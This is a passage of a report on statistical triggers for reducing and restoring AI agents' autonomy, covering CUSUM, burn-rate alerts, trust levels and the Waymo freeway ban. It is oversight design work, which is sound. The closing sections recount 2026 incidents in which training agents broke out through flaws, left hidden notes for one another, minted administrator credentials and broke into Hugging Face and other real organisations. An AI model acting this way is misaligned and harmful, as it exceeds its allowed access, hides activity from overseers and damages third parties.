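The company first has to name the rise it wants to catch. Suppose it wants to detect a change from 2 violations a week to 6. For a week with $x$ violations, it compares how likely that count would be at each rate and takes the logarithm of the ratio:

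$$\ln\frac{e^{-6}\,6^{x}/x!}{e^{-2}\,2^{x}/x!} = x\ln 3 - 4$$

A positive result favours the higher rate. Dividing by $\ln 3$ turns it into $x - k$, with $k = (6-2)/\ln 3 = 3.64$. A week with 4 violations is therefore slight evidence of a rise, and a week with 3 is slight evidence against one. Each Monday the company updates the total:

$$S_{\text{new}} = \max(0,\; S_{\text{old}} + x - k)$$

The trigger fires when $S$ reaches a threshold $h$, set here at 3. Without the floor at zero, a long quiet period would push $S$ far below zero, and a later rise would have to make up that ground before the trigger could fire.

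In the invented series below, the true rate triples at the start of week 6.

| Week | Violations $x$ | $x - k$ | $S$ | Four-week count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1.64 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 4 | 0.36 | 0.36 | – |
| 3 | 1 | −2.64 | 0 | – |
| 4 | 0 | −3.64 | 0 | 7 |
| 5 | 2 | −1.64 | 0 | 7 |
| 6 | 5 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 8 |
| 7 | 6 | 2.36 | **3.72** | 13 |
| 8 | 7 | 3.36 | 7.08 | **20** |

The CUSUM crosses its threshold in week 7, and the window count crosses its own a week later. In week 7 the window still includes the quiet fourth and fifth weeks, so its count is only 13. With other series, the window count crosses first. For example, three weeks with 3 violations each, followed by one with 6, would bring the four-week count to 15, while $S$ would only be 2.36.

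A fair comparison needs averages over many possible series. One can calculate them by treating each value of $S$ as a state, with known chances of moving to every other state. Knoth's software *pois.cusum.arl* does this for Poisson counts. With $h = 3$, the company's CUSUM gives a false alarm about every 150 weeks, compared with every 94 weeks for the four-week window. It also detects a tripling slightly sooner, in about 2.1 weeks on average rather than 2.3.

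The CUSUM's performance depends on choosing the right rise to look for. If the rate only doubles to 4 a week, this CUSUM takes about 5.5 weeks to raise an alarm. If the rate goes up by half to 3 a week, the delay is about 17 weeks, because 3 is less than $k$ and $S$ falls in an average week even though the rate has risen. The alarm then depends on a run of unusually high weekly counts. *Many Steps into One* (2026), which uses a CUSUM to decide when an agent should stop reusing stored reasoning, notes that analyses of mistuned versions have tended to assume that the total climbs after the change. A company that worries about smaller rises can run a second CUSUM, with a $k$ of 2.47 for a change from 2 to 3 a week, but this would add false alarms.

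*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) pairs a window with a CUSUM in a system that routes requests among companies hosting the same open-weight language models. The system approves a provider for a type of task based on accuracy over its 200 most recent labelled observations, then uses a CUSUM to monitor approved providers for decline. This split also suits agents, because a window gives the broad, steady picture of performance needed to grant permission, while a CUSUM gives the early notice of a change needed to withdraw it.

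### What the optimality proofs assume

Few monitoring rules have as much theory behind them as Page's. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, showed that simple rules can be asymptotically optimal for this kind of problem, meaning that they approach the best possible performance as false alarms become rarer. The review *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) explains his criterion. He considered every rule whose average time to a false alarm is at least $\gamma$. For each one, he took the longest expected delay, assuming the least favourable starting date for the change and the least favourable record before it. When $\gamma$ is large, the shortest such delay is approximately:

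$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{I}$$

Here $I$ is the average evidence from each observation after the change. A CUSUM (Page's rule) achieves this delay. *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, 1986) then proved that the rule is exactly optimal under this criterion, even when $\gamma$ is not large.

For the company's tripling, $I = 6\ln 3 - 4 = 2.59$. With $\gamma$ at 150 weeks, the formula gives 1.9 weeks, close to the 2.1 from the direct calculation. Doubling the time between false alarms adds only $\ln 2/2.59$, or about a quarter of a week, to the delay. It adds more for smaller changes, because each week then provides less evidence. A CUSUM tuned to a doubling has an $I$ of 0.77, so the same improvement adds about 0.9 weeks. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* gives the general pattern for a drop in accuracy of size $\Delta$, where the delay grows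 as $1/\Delta^2$, so a drop half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

The exact result assumes independent observations and known distributions before and after the change, but records of AI agents meet neither condition.

Setting the threshold starts with estimating the normal rate. A company that has found 52 violations in 26 weeks will estimate 2 a week, but the true rate could easily be between 1.5 and 2.5. If it is 2.5, a four-week count will reach 15 by chance at 8.3% of checks, about four times the 2% that the managers agreed to accept. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) handles this uncertainty by designing the CUSUM for the least favourable pair of distributions within a plausible range. That version is generally slower than one built for the correct distributions, but this is reasonable when nobody knows what they are. *Real-Time Detection and Repair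 of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), which applies CUSUM alarms to the behaviour of language-model agents, found that its baseline had to be recalibrated for every deployment. Recalibrating is risky if the agents have already begun to get worse, because the company will record the worse behaviour as normal.

The assumption that violations are independent is also doubtful. *Many Steps into One* cites evidence that language models' errors are correlated and that the models used to judge them are noisy. Suppose the company's violations come in pairs, because a confused agent that breaks one rule usually breaks another. The average is still 8 every four weeks, from 4 incidents of 2 violations each. But 8 incidents are now enough to pass the threshold of 15, and the chance of 8 or more is 5.1%, three times the Poisson figure. Counting incidents instead of violations would fix this problem, but it would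 not help if a faulty software update caused many agents to fail separately in the same week.

The company can't avoid such assumptions by setting the threshold from its own history, because two years of records contain only 26 separate four-week windows, far too few to show what happens 2% of the time.

Theory offers partial remedies. The review credits Lai with extending the optimality result to dependent observations in 1998, provided that one can state how each observation depends on earlier ones and that some regularity conditions hold. Nobody has such a model for a fleet of coding agents. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) presents an alarm that relies on weaker assumptions. It limits the chance of a false alarm over a fixed number of yes-or-no safety outcomes. The outcomes need not be independent, but the chance of a bad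 one, given everything that has happened so far, must never exceed a rate registered in advance. The paper also bounds the number of excess events that can occur before an alarm, but the bound does not account for how rare the events are. For 40,000 tasks, it allows several hundred excess violations, when the normal number is 8. The alarm would usually fire much sooner than the bound guarantees.

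The right measure of delay also depends on what causes the change. *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (2009), drawing on work by Moustakides, explains that Lorden's measure suits a change whose timing depends on the earlier observations. Pollak's milder measure assumes that the change comes from an independent source, such as a new model version released on a fixed date. A company that expects attackers who can see the violation count and wait until it is low should judge its rule by Lorden's worst-case measure.

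Detection can take much longer in practice than the theoretical minimum. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) looks for the point at which a model's answer begins to contain invented content. Under its assumptions, the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a 1% false-alarm rate. Its trained CUSUM took 11 to 13 tokens, counting only the cases it caught, which was still much faster than the 31 tokens taken by a simpler method that scored each token separately. Page's rule seems worth using on AI data even without the conditions that make it optimal, as long as the theoretical delay isn't treated as a forecast.

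### Burn-rate alerts

Engineers who run online services face a similar choice of windows and often use more than one. Google starts from a *service-level objective*, such as a target that 99.9% of requests will succeed over 30 days. The 0.1% of requests that may fail is the *error budget*. The *burn rate* is how fast a service uses up this budget, so a burn rate of 1 exhausts it in 30 days and a rate of 2 in 15.

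Google judges an alert by four measures: precision, the share of alerts that correspond to significant events; recall, the share of significant events that produce an alert; detection time; and reset time, how long the alert keeps firing after someone fixes the problem. Its guide shows where several simple rules fail. An alert that fires whenever errors reach 0.1% over 10 minutes detects problems quickly, but it could fire 144 times a day on a service that meets its objective. A 36-hour window is more precise, but the alert keeps firing for 36 hours after a total outage.

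A burn-rate threshold improves on both. If using 5% of the budget in one hour is serious, the threshold for a one-hour window is a burn rate of 36:

$$\text{burn rate} = \frac{\text{share of budget} \times \text{budget period}}{\text{window}} = \frac{0.05 \times 720\text{ hours}}{1\text{ hour}} = 36$$

But a service with a steady burn rate of 35 would exhaust its budget in 20.5 hours without ever setting off the alert. Google therefore recommends several windows at once:

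| Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Budget used | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 2% | Call an engineer immediately |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 5% | Call an engineer immediately |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 10% | Open a ticket |

Any of these rows can produce an alert, so a fast burn triggers one quickly and a slow burn still triggers one eventually. Within a row, the burn rate over both windows must exceed the row's threshold. The long window shows that the problem is big enough to matter, and the short one shows that it is still happening. The alert ends soon after the errors stop, because the burn rate over the short window falls below the threshold.

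The invented company could borrow the idea of several windows by adding a one-week rule to its four-week threshold of 15. The new rule would trigger at 8 violations in a week, which happens about once in 17 years at the normal rate, so it would add almost no false alarms. If the rate suddenly rose sixfold to 12 a week, the four-week rule would have a 79% chance of triggering at the first check, and the one-week rule would have a 91% chance.

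Requiring a short window as well is less useful for a throttle. It would let the restriction end as soon as violations fell, and they might have fallen only because people were now approving every merge.

Windows of minutes or hours are also too short for the company's serious violations, which are rare. At 2 a week, a single violation in an hour is 84 times the average hourly rate. Google describes the same problem for services with little traffic. If a service receives 10 requests an hour and one fails, the burn rate for that hour is 100, and the failure has used 13.9% of the month's budget. Google's suggestions include combining related services, choosing a longer window, and generating artificial requests to provide more data. For the company, the artificial requests would be test tasks that tempt agents to break a rule. Google warns that artificial requests can succeed while real users'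 requests fail, and agents could likewise pass the test tasks while still breaking rules in real work.

With an objective of 99.999%, a total outage uses up the month's budget in 26 seconds, which is too fast for any alert to help. Google's answer is to design the service so that such an outage is extremely unlikely, for example by releasing each change to 1% of users first.

### When a false alarm costs work and a miss costs harm

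Whatever the window or formula, someone has to decide which error is worse. Google's *How to alert on SLOs* says that nobody can optimise all four measures at once. Dai and colleagues want organisations to set thresholds by explicitly trading off missed detections, false alarms, delay and the workload of human reviewers.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) shows this trade-off in monitors that check a language model's output. One can set the monitor's threshold to limit either false alarms or the chance that it never flags an unsafe output. The paper took the second approach in a test on factual errors. Keeping missed errors low produced many false alarms, and more for Claude than for Mistral, because a larger share of Claude's outputs were correct. Making a model safer therefore does not make its monitor more precise, and if anything, a strict, fixed limit on missed errors leads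 to more false alarms as the model improves.

The costs themselves can determine the threshold. Suppose that a week of throttling costs the company $10,000 in reviewers' time, that a serious violation costs $10,000, and that throttling would prevent the extra violations. A tripled rate means 4 more violations a week, or $40,000. Looking only at the coming week, the company should throttle when the probability $p$ that the rate has tripled satisfies:

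$$p \times 40{,}000 > 10{,}000, \quad\text{so}\quad p > 25\%$$

To find $p$, the company needs a prior estimate of how often such changes happen. Say it assumes a 2% chance each week, or about one change a year. After a week with 6 violations, Bayes' rule raises the probability from 2% to 21%, which is not quite enough to justify acting. If there are 5 more violations the next week, the probability rises to 57% and the company should act. If each violation cost $20,000, the probability needed to justify acting would be 12.5%, and the company should have acted after the first week.

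This way of deciding also has a theoretical basis. *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change*, by Karunamuni and Zhang, explains that Shiryaev solved the problem for a change that is equally likely to arrive at each step. His rule is to stop as soon as the probability of a change exceeds a fixed level. The 25% line is a short-sighted version of this rule because it ignores what the company could learn by waiting another week. A company with one year of experience also has hardly any basis for the 2% prior, and someone who wants to avoid a throttle can argue for a smaller number. It is safer to agree on the prior when the company writes the rule, and to test how much the decision changes if the prior is 1% or 5%.

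Where harm matters far more than reviewers' time, it may be better to fix the acceptable delay first and then minimise false alarms. Mei (2006) does this in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, whereas most of the literature fixes the rate of false alarms and then minimises the delay. Suppose the managers decide that, on average, a tripling may cause no more than 8 extra violations before the trigger fires. At 4 extra a week, that allows an average delay of two weeks. The CUSUM with $h = 3$ takes 2.1 weeks, which is slightly too long. Lowering $h$ to 2.5 cuts the delay to two weeks, but the company then has to accept a false alarm about every 110 weeks.

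## Deciding what is reduced and how autonomy is restored

When a trigger fires, everyone involved should already know what the agents lose and what has to happen before they get it back. The invented company's throttle requires a person to approve every merge, but the company could have chosen many other restrictions. The table lists seven, roughly from mild to severe. The last column shows what the company can still learn about its agents under each one, which matters when it decides whether to lift the restriction.

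| Restriction | Risk it reduces | Work it stops or slows | What the company can still learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | A fault that spreads through many systems before anyone notices | Large batch jobs | Normal behaviour, from fewer cases |
| Fewer tools | Misuse of one function, such as sending email | Tasks that need the tool | Nothing about how agents would use the tool |
| No write access | Damage to code and data | Fixes and merges, but not reading or drafting | What agents would have written, but not its effects |
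| Limited network reach | Data theft and attacks on outsiders | Web research, installing software | Blocked attempts to connect, if anyone logs them |
| Shorter unsupervised runs | Errors that build up over long tasks | Overnight and multi-day jobs | Behaviour in short tasks only |
| Approval for every action | Any harmful act that a reviewer can recognise | Nearly everything, at the reviewers' pace | Every proposed action, including those refused |
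| Suspension | All further harm from the agents | Everything | Old logs and isolated tests |

The severity depends on the job. A coding agent may hardly notice losing the internet, while a research agent would become almost useless.

The restriction also has to fit the risk. A rate limit would not stop an agent from copying the customer database with a single command, but a limit on network access could. The invented company's throttle, which requires approval for merges, prevents only some of the violations the company counts, because an agent that opens the database without permission does so long before it proposes a merge.

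Requiring approval for every action covers the most risks, but it takes a lot of reviewer time. If each of the company's 10,000 weekly tasks takes 20 actions and a reviewer spends 10 seconds on each action, the reviews take about 556 hours a week, which is full-time work for 14 people. Ten seconds is barely enough to read a command, let alone work out what it will do. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues warn in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate its human reviewers when there is too much activity for them to check.

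Their proposal for future markets in which AI agents trade with one another includes automatic *circuit breakers* with several levels of response. In mild cases, the market raises transaction costs or limits request rates for particular agents. In severe cases, it pauses all non-essential activity. It can also quarantine agents under strict resource quotas, or disable a dangerous class of functions, such as tools for self-modification. The paper has no experiments, but it identifies a practical problem for any throttle. An agent may have delegated parts of its task, so whoever stops it also needs a record of the processes it has started elsewhere.

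Another problem is timing, because an agent that loses write access halfway through moving a database may leave the data in a worse state than if it had finished. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system in which agents repair faults in a large cloud provider's network. The system saves each device's configuration before an agent changes it, and restores it automatically if later checks fail. It also estimates which services and customers an action could affect, and sends the action to a person if the possible damage exceeds a set limit. A throttle could lower that limit, so that agents kept all their tools but could no longer change anything important on their own.

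### Restricting one kind of work at a time

Malik, who works in networking at Microsoft Azure, gives the agents five trust levels. At level 0 they only suggest repairs, at level 1 they need approval before acting, and at level 2 people review their work afterwards. At level 3 they handle approved categories of incident without human involvement, and at level 4 they can also revise their own procedures. Agents move up a level only after sustained good results on every metric, including the success rate, unnecessary repairs, automatic rollbacks and how often people override them.

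If agents fail too often on one category of incident within a time window, they drop to a lower level of autonomy for that category and keep their current level elsewhere. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can return to giving advice only.

This limits the damage from a false alarm, but it leaves less evidence for each decision. Suppose the invented company's 2 violations a week are spread evenly across ten kinds of work. Each kind then averages 0.8 violations in four weeks. To keep the chance of a false alarm for each kind below 2% at each check, its threshold has to be 4, five times the normal count. The chance of a false alarm somewhere among the ten is still 8.7% at each check, compared with 1.7% for the single threshold of 15. That may be acceptable, since each false alarm restricts only a tenth of the work. The company would still need the overall threshold to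 detect a small deterioration that affected every kind of work.

Malik reports that the agents resolve over 90% of well-understood faults without human help, that fewer than 5% of cases involve an unnecessary repair, and that none of the unnecessary repairs affected customers. However, Malik is describing his own system. The paper does not give the thresholds or the number of demotions, so readers cannot tell how much the demotion rule contributed to these results.

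### What earns autonomy back

Weber and Taneja give the most precise conditions for promotion. Their agent begins by only observing. It then drafts work that a person reviews in full, later proposes work that needs approval before it has any outside effect, and finally acts alone under monitoring. After the first step, which needs only a person's authorisation, every promotion has to satisfy two conditions on the correction rate $\rho$:

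$$\rho(W_t) < \rho(W_{t-3}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \rho(W_t) \le \tau_{\text{corr}}$$

An agent can be promoted only if it needs fewer corrections than it did three windows earlier and its current correction rate is no higher than a fixed limit. If the company has a validated automatic quality scorer, a set share of the agent's outputs must also pass it. A person must authorise the promotion, and the system must record that decision. The system demotes an agent when its correction rate exceeds a separate limit, or when the agent is too uncertain because the work differs from what it has seen before. A demoted agent has to meet all the promotion conditions again.

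The requirement to improve can exclude agents with excellent records, while recently demoted agents meet it easily. An agent with 2 corrections in every window of 200 outputs fails because its rate has not fallen. An agent that needed no corrections three windows ago cannot pass, because its rate cannot fall below zero. But an agent demoted after 11 corrections in 200 meets the requirement when it returns to an ordinary 4, even if the 11 were just bad luck. For such an agent, protection comes mainly from the fixed limit and the human authorisation.

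The fixed limit depends on reviewers catching errors. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may mean reviewers have stopped checking carefully, and recommend *seeded checks*, in which someone plants known errors to see whether reviewers find them. If reviewers find only half of the planted errors, a measured correction rate of 2% suggests a true error rate of about 4%. Weber and Taneja work for a vendor, Pheo Inc., and their pilot did not test demotion or promotion. They also publish no values for the two limits, so it is unclear how far apart the limits should be.

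*Safe-SDL* requires a root-cause analysis and a verified fix after an incident. This makes sense for rare events, because periods without incidents are normal and so prove little. If 300 operations pass without an incident, we can be 95% confident only that the incident rate is below about 1%. The invented company would need about 15,000 tasks without a serious violation to show that such violations occur in fewer than 0.02% of tasks, its normal rate.

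### Why restoration needs a stricter threshold

The simplest rule would throttle the agents when the four-week count reaches 15 and release them when it falls below 15. Suppose the agents have got worse and commit exactly 4 violations in every week they can merge freely, but exactly 2 in every throttled week, because approval of merges prevents half the violations.

| Week | Agents during the week | Violations | Four-week count | Decision for the next week |
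|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Free | 4 | 16 | Throttle |
| 5 | Throttled | 2 | 14 | Release |
| 6 | Free | 4 | 14 | Leave free |
| 7 | Free | 4 | 14 | Leave free |
| 8 | Free | 4 | 14 | Leave free |
| 9 | Free | 4 | 16 | Throttle |
| 10 | Throttled | 2 | 14 | Release |

The agents are throttled one week in five, although nothing about them has changed. This lowers the average only from 4 violations a week to 3.6, while permanent throttling would have lowered it to 2. Employees also have to change how they work twice every five weeks.

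Engineers prevent this kind of switching with *hysteresis*, using different thresholds for turning something on and off. A thermostat might start the heating at 19 degrees and stop it at 21. The company could likewise throttle at 15 and release at 8, its normal count. In the same example, the agents would then spend four weeks throttled and four weeks free, and average 3 violations a week. That is better, but the company would still release agents that were as bad as before.

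The mistake is that 8 is the normal count for free agents. If approval prevents half the violations, healthy agents under the throttle would have only about 4 in four weeks, and the agents in the example would have 8. The restoration threshold has to separate those two cases. Once chance comes back in, with violations following a Poisson distribution as before, the possible rules compare as follows:

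| Release if the count under the throttle is | Healthy agents pass | Agents still twice as bad pass |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15 in four weeks | Nearly 100% | 98% |
| 8 or fewer in four weeks | 98% | 59% |
| 5 or fewer in four weeks | 79% | 19% |
| 10 or fewer in eight weeks | 82% | 8% |

The eight-week rule is the best of these because it releases the fewest bad agents and still passes most healthy ones. A company can also use a longer window for restoration than for demotion, since the throttle limits the harm in the meantime.

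However, agents that fail can try again. If bad agents have an 8% chance of passing and the company tests them on six separate eight-week windows in a year, their chance of passing at least once is about 38%. Checking every week would raise that chance further. This is a strong reason to require a diagnosis or a human decision as well as a good count, and to record how many times the agents have already failed.

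A strict rule also makes false alarms more expensive. A week of throttling costs the company $10,000, so a restriction that lasts at least eight weeks costs at least $80,000. With a new false alarm about every 94 weeks, the average is about $44,000 a year. The company can reduce this cost by releasing the agents early if investigators find that the alarm came from a measurement error, such as a broader definition of a violation, but it shouldn't release them early just because nobody has found a cause.

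Restoring autonomy has to be possible in practice. Mehta wants controls to relax when AI capabilities are advancing more slowly, partly because he expects a framework that visibly relaxes to survive changes of government better than one that only tightens. The same is probably true inside a company, where managers will look for ways around a restriction that never ends.

### Learning about agents that are no longer free

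The calculation above assumes that approval prevents half the violations. The company may not know this, because it can no longer observe what the agents would do without approval. It can recover some of this information by counting the refused merges that would have been violations. If 8 violations occur in four throttled weeks and reviewers refuse 8 more merges that would have been violations, there would have been 16 without approval, which the company can compare with its normal count of 8. This method requires reviewers to record why they refused each merge, which they may neglect when they are busy.

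An agent's proposals under review can still differ from what it would do unsupervised. It may learn to rely on reviewers to catch its mistakes, or behave more carefully because it recognises that someone is checking. Some restrictions also prevent the behaviour that reviewers would need to measure. An agent without an email tool can't send bad emails, so the absence of bad emails doesn't help reviewers decide whether to restore the tool.

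The company can compromise by restoring autonomy on a random 10% of tasks. This limits any harm and lets the company compare those tasks with the ones still restricted. But at the normal rate, the unrestricted 10% would produce one serious violation every five weeks, and the company would need 40 weeks to see as many unrestricted tasks as it normally sees in four. Partial release works better with more common, less serious breaches that can serve as early signs. If agents normally open the customer database unnecessarily 100 times a week, the unrestricted tasks would produce about 10 such breaches a week, and a doubling to 20 would usually be visible within a week.

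### Automatic action or guided discretion

A company or regulator can make the reduction automatic, or let someone decide after seeing the indicator. Mehta chooses the second option, which he calls "guided discretion", for his sector-wide Capability Surge Index. Officials must respond publicly to the index but need not follow it. He concedes that officials cannot tell from the index whether they are seeing a genuine acceleration, competitive racing or the spread of ideas between laboratories. He notes that the credit-to-GDP gap has a similar defect, since it can't be used to separate a dangerous credit boom from harmless growth in financial services. He sees the index as a way to make officials justify their decisions publicly against a common number.

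The case for discretion is strongest when the indicator is ambiguous and the response is disruptive. An automatic sector-wide restriction could stop useful work at every large laboratory because of a flaw in one formula. Officials may also know something that the indicator doesn't measure, and discretion lets them tighten controls before the indicator crosses a threshold.

Ambiguity also makes discretion easy to abuse. Managers can nearly always find a plausible reason to dismiss a bad reading, such as stricter reviewers that month or unusually hard tasks. Each explanation may be reasonable, but managers who are about to launch a product will find it more convincing than they should. Under an automatic rule, the throttle takes effect before they investigate, so a long investigation doesn't prolong the danger.

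With the invented company's costs, throttling is worthwhile whenever the chance that the violation rate has tripled is above 25%. Suspending every agent might cost $200,000 a week, far more than the violations cost, so automatic suspension would not be justified even if every alarm were real. So a company should make the mild, reversible step automatic and leave the severe ones to a named person, unless the possible harm is far larger than in this example.

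Human judgement is better suited to deciding when to restore autonomy than when to reduce it, because the indicator is least informative while the agents are restricted. Weber and Taneja's design follows this pattern. Tomašev and colleagues want a halted system to resume fully only after someone has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. They also want a procedure for safely resuming work if the halt proves unnecessary. Mehta's own proposal is also partly automatic, with tighter controls on an individual model as soon as a dangerous-capability test crosses a threshold declared in advance, whatever the slower measures show.

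### California's restrictions on driverless cars

California law already allows partial restrictions on driverless cars. In April 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for these cars, gained the power to limit a manufacturer's fleet size, locations, speed and operation in bad weather when public safety requires it, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes the changes as the most significant since the state first permitted driverless testing and deployment in 2018. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the rules as in force, with the emergency-response provisions applying from 1 July. The Teamsters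 (2026), a union, argue in a lawsuit that the state must repeal the part that admits heavy trucks because the process behind it was so flawed.

The four limits are easy to apply to software agents. A company could limit how many copies run, which systems they can reach and how fast they act, and could stop them from operating in difficult conditions such as a network outage. The California rules also require manufacturers to report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled, and these data are enough to calculate several slow indicators.

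Enforcement, however, can begin with a single event. A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance, which starts a department review. Jacobs reports in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis* that if the manufacturer can't fix the problem, the department may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

The department partially restricted Waymo, which runs one of the country's largest fleets of driverless taxis, in November 2026. Waymo had voluntarily stopped its freeway rides in May after cars drove into construction zones, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 5 November, three of its cars entered another construction zone, and the next day one tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic.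 Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the department banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

The ban covered freeways but let Waymo keep carrying passengers on ordinary streets, including with its more than 1,000 cars in Los Angeles. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show the department that its corrections work. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had made corrections in response to the May incidents. The main danger of restoring autonomy after a fix is that the company may have corrected one cause without correcting the whole problem. Some of the evidence for the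 next decision will come from freeway tests that Waymo is continuing with trained specialists behind the wheel. Those tests can show how often a person has to take over, but not how the car would have handled the situation alone.

California's action is a good precedent for graded restrictions and for putting the burden of proof on the operator, but a poor one for numerical triggers. The department judged that the cars were an "imminent hazard" after particular incidents, and the condition it announced for lifting the ban also depends on judgement. A crash rate might have suggested that no ban was needed. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, although accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles had tripled the previous year as the fleet grew. The freeway incidents in construction zones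 involved no collisions or injuries, according to Waymo, so they would not have raised the crash rate. A count of cars entering closed construction zones would have shown the problem if someone had chosen to track it.

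## Delay between a rise in risk and the reduction of autonomy

A driverless car stuck in a construction zone is visible to everyone on the road. An AI agent's violation may be visible only in a log, which can sit for months before anyone reads it. The detection times calculated earlier left out this wait, along with the time engineers need to withdraw permissions. The full lag has six parts:

| Part of the lag | It ends when | What shortens it | Would a better statistical test help? |
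|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | The riskier agents commit their first extra violations | Test tasks that tempt agents, counts of lesser breaches | No, because there are no data yet |
| Discovery | A person or monitor finds a violation | Reading more logs, sooner | No |
| Classification | Someone decides that it was serious | Written definitions, trained staff on call | No |
| Update of the indicator | The count crosses its threshold | A CUSUM, several windows, more frequent checks | Yes |
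| Decision | Someone orders the throttle | Making the step automatic | No |
| Enforcement | The agents have actually lost the permission | Central control of permissions, a list of every running agent | No |

Suppose the invented company's violations triple from 2 to 6 a week. Reviewers take three weeks to find each violation and half a week to classify it, and engineers take a week to withdraw the merge permission. The four-week count adds 2.3 weeks on average, including the wait for the extra violations to happen. The total lag is 6.8 weeks, during which the agents commit about 27 extra violations. Replacing the count with the CUSUM would shorten the lag by a day and a half and prevent about one of these violations, while finding violations within a day would shorten it by almost three weeks and prevent about 11.

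### How long discovery took in 2026

OpenAI's technical report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, gives enough dates to separate several parts of the delay. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a service that OpenAI ran to supply them with software packages. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access.

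On 26 June, agents taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym gained administrator access to Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day because something was probing the internal network. Responders traced the activity to the test and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The run continued until Artifactory failed under the load on 4 July. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

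The next day, agents reached the internet through a different flaw. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, and on 17 July OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected. Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its agents. On 20 July, it found that they held credentials that Hugging Face already knew were stolen.

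In June, discovery took a day and classification took eight more. OpenAI had a good alert and people to investigate it, but did not treat the findings as a reason to stop the agents. Even after 5 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the message board was.

Discovery took much longer at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July prompted the company to check its own hacking tests. In these tests, Claude had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations,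 in incidents dating back to April.

That review missed another case. According to Anthropic's later assessment, published on 9 September, the search for relevant transcripts had overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access, so the reviewers never read them. Staff found these runs in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In one of them, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked third parties in January.

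| Incident | Happened | Found | Time to discovery | First restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into third-party systems | January | August | About 7 months | 23 July, before anyone knew of this incident |
| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | 24 July | Up to 16 weeks | 23 July, all hacking tests stopped |
| OpenAI agents take control of Artifactory | 26 June | Alert on 27 June, extent clear on 5 July | 1 to 9 days | 5 July, service taken offline |
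| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 7 to 9 days | 20 July, ExploitGym blocked |

If Anthropic had kept a weekly count of break-ins, the count would have stayed at zero from January until late July, and no statistical test can detect a rise in a row of zeros. A company also cannot rely on its victims to report break-ins. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the delay might have been much longer.

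A company may change how it classifies an incident even after discovering it. On 30 July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, because Claude seemed to believe that its targets were simulated. Six weeks later, the company had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had acted recklessly. Under a rule that counted misbehaviour by agents but not mistakes in setting up their environment, such incidents might be left out of the count in July and added by September.

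Companies also have to decide which violations count as serious. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites or worked around a restriction to reach data. Anthropic considers these significantly less severe than the break-ins. A count of serious violations could reasonably exclude them all, but the company should decide this before a particular case arises.

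Enforcement can be slow too. OpenAI needed nine days to shut down the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack and that model's close relatives. In the early hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. OpenAI believed it had shut down every workload involving that family of models by 23 July, and it stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. It then found another version from the same family running and shut it down on 29 July.

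The agents' access was also hard to revoke. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material left over from the earlier activity and used it to make themselves new administrator credentials. A throttle therefore has to cancel any credentials that agents could have made or copied, as well as the ones the company gave them.

### What late discoveries do to the count

Late discovery can stop a trigger from firing at all. Suppose the invented company's reviewers have always found every violation within a week. The agents then start making longer and more complicated changes, and their violations triple to 6 a week. Reviewers find half of these in the same week and the other half eight weeks later. The table uses exact averages to exclude random variation.

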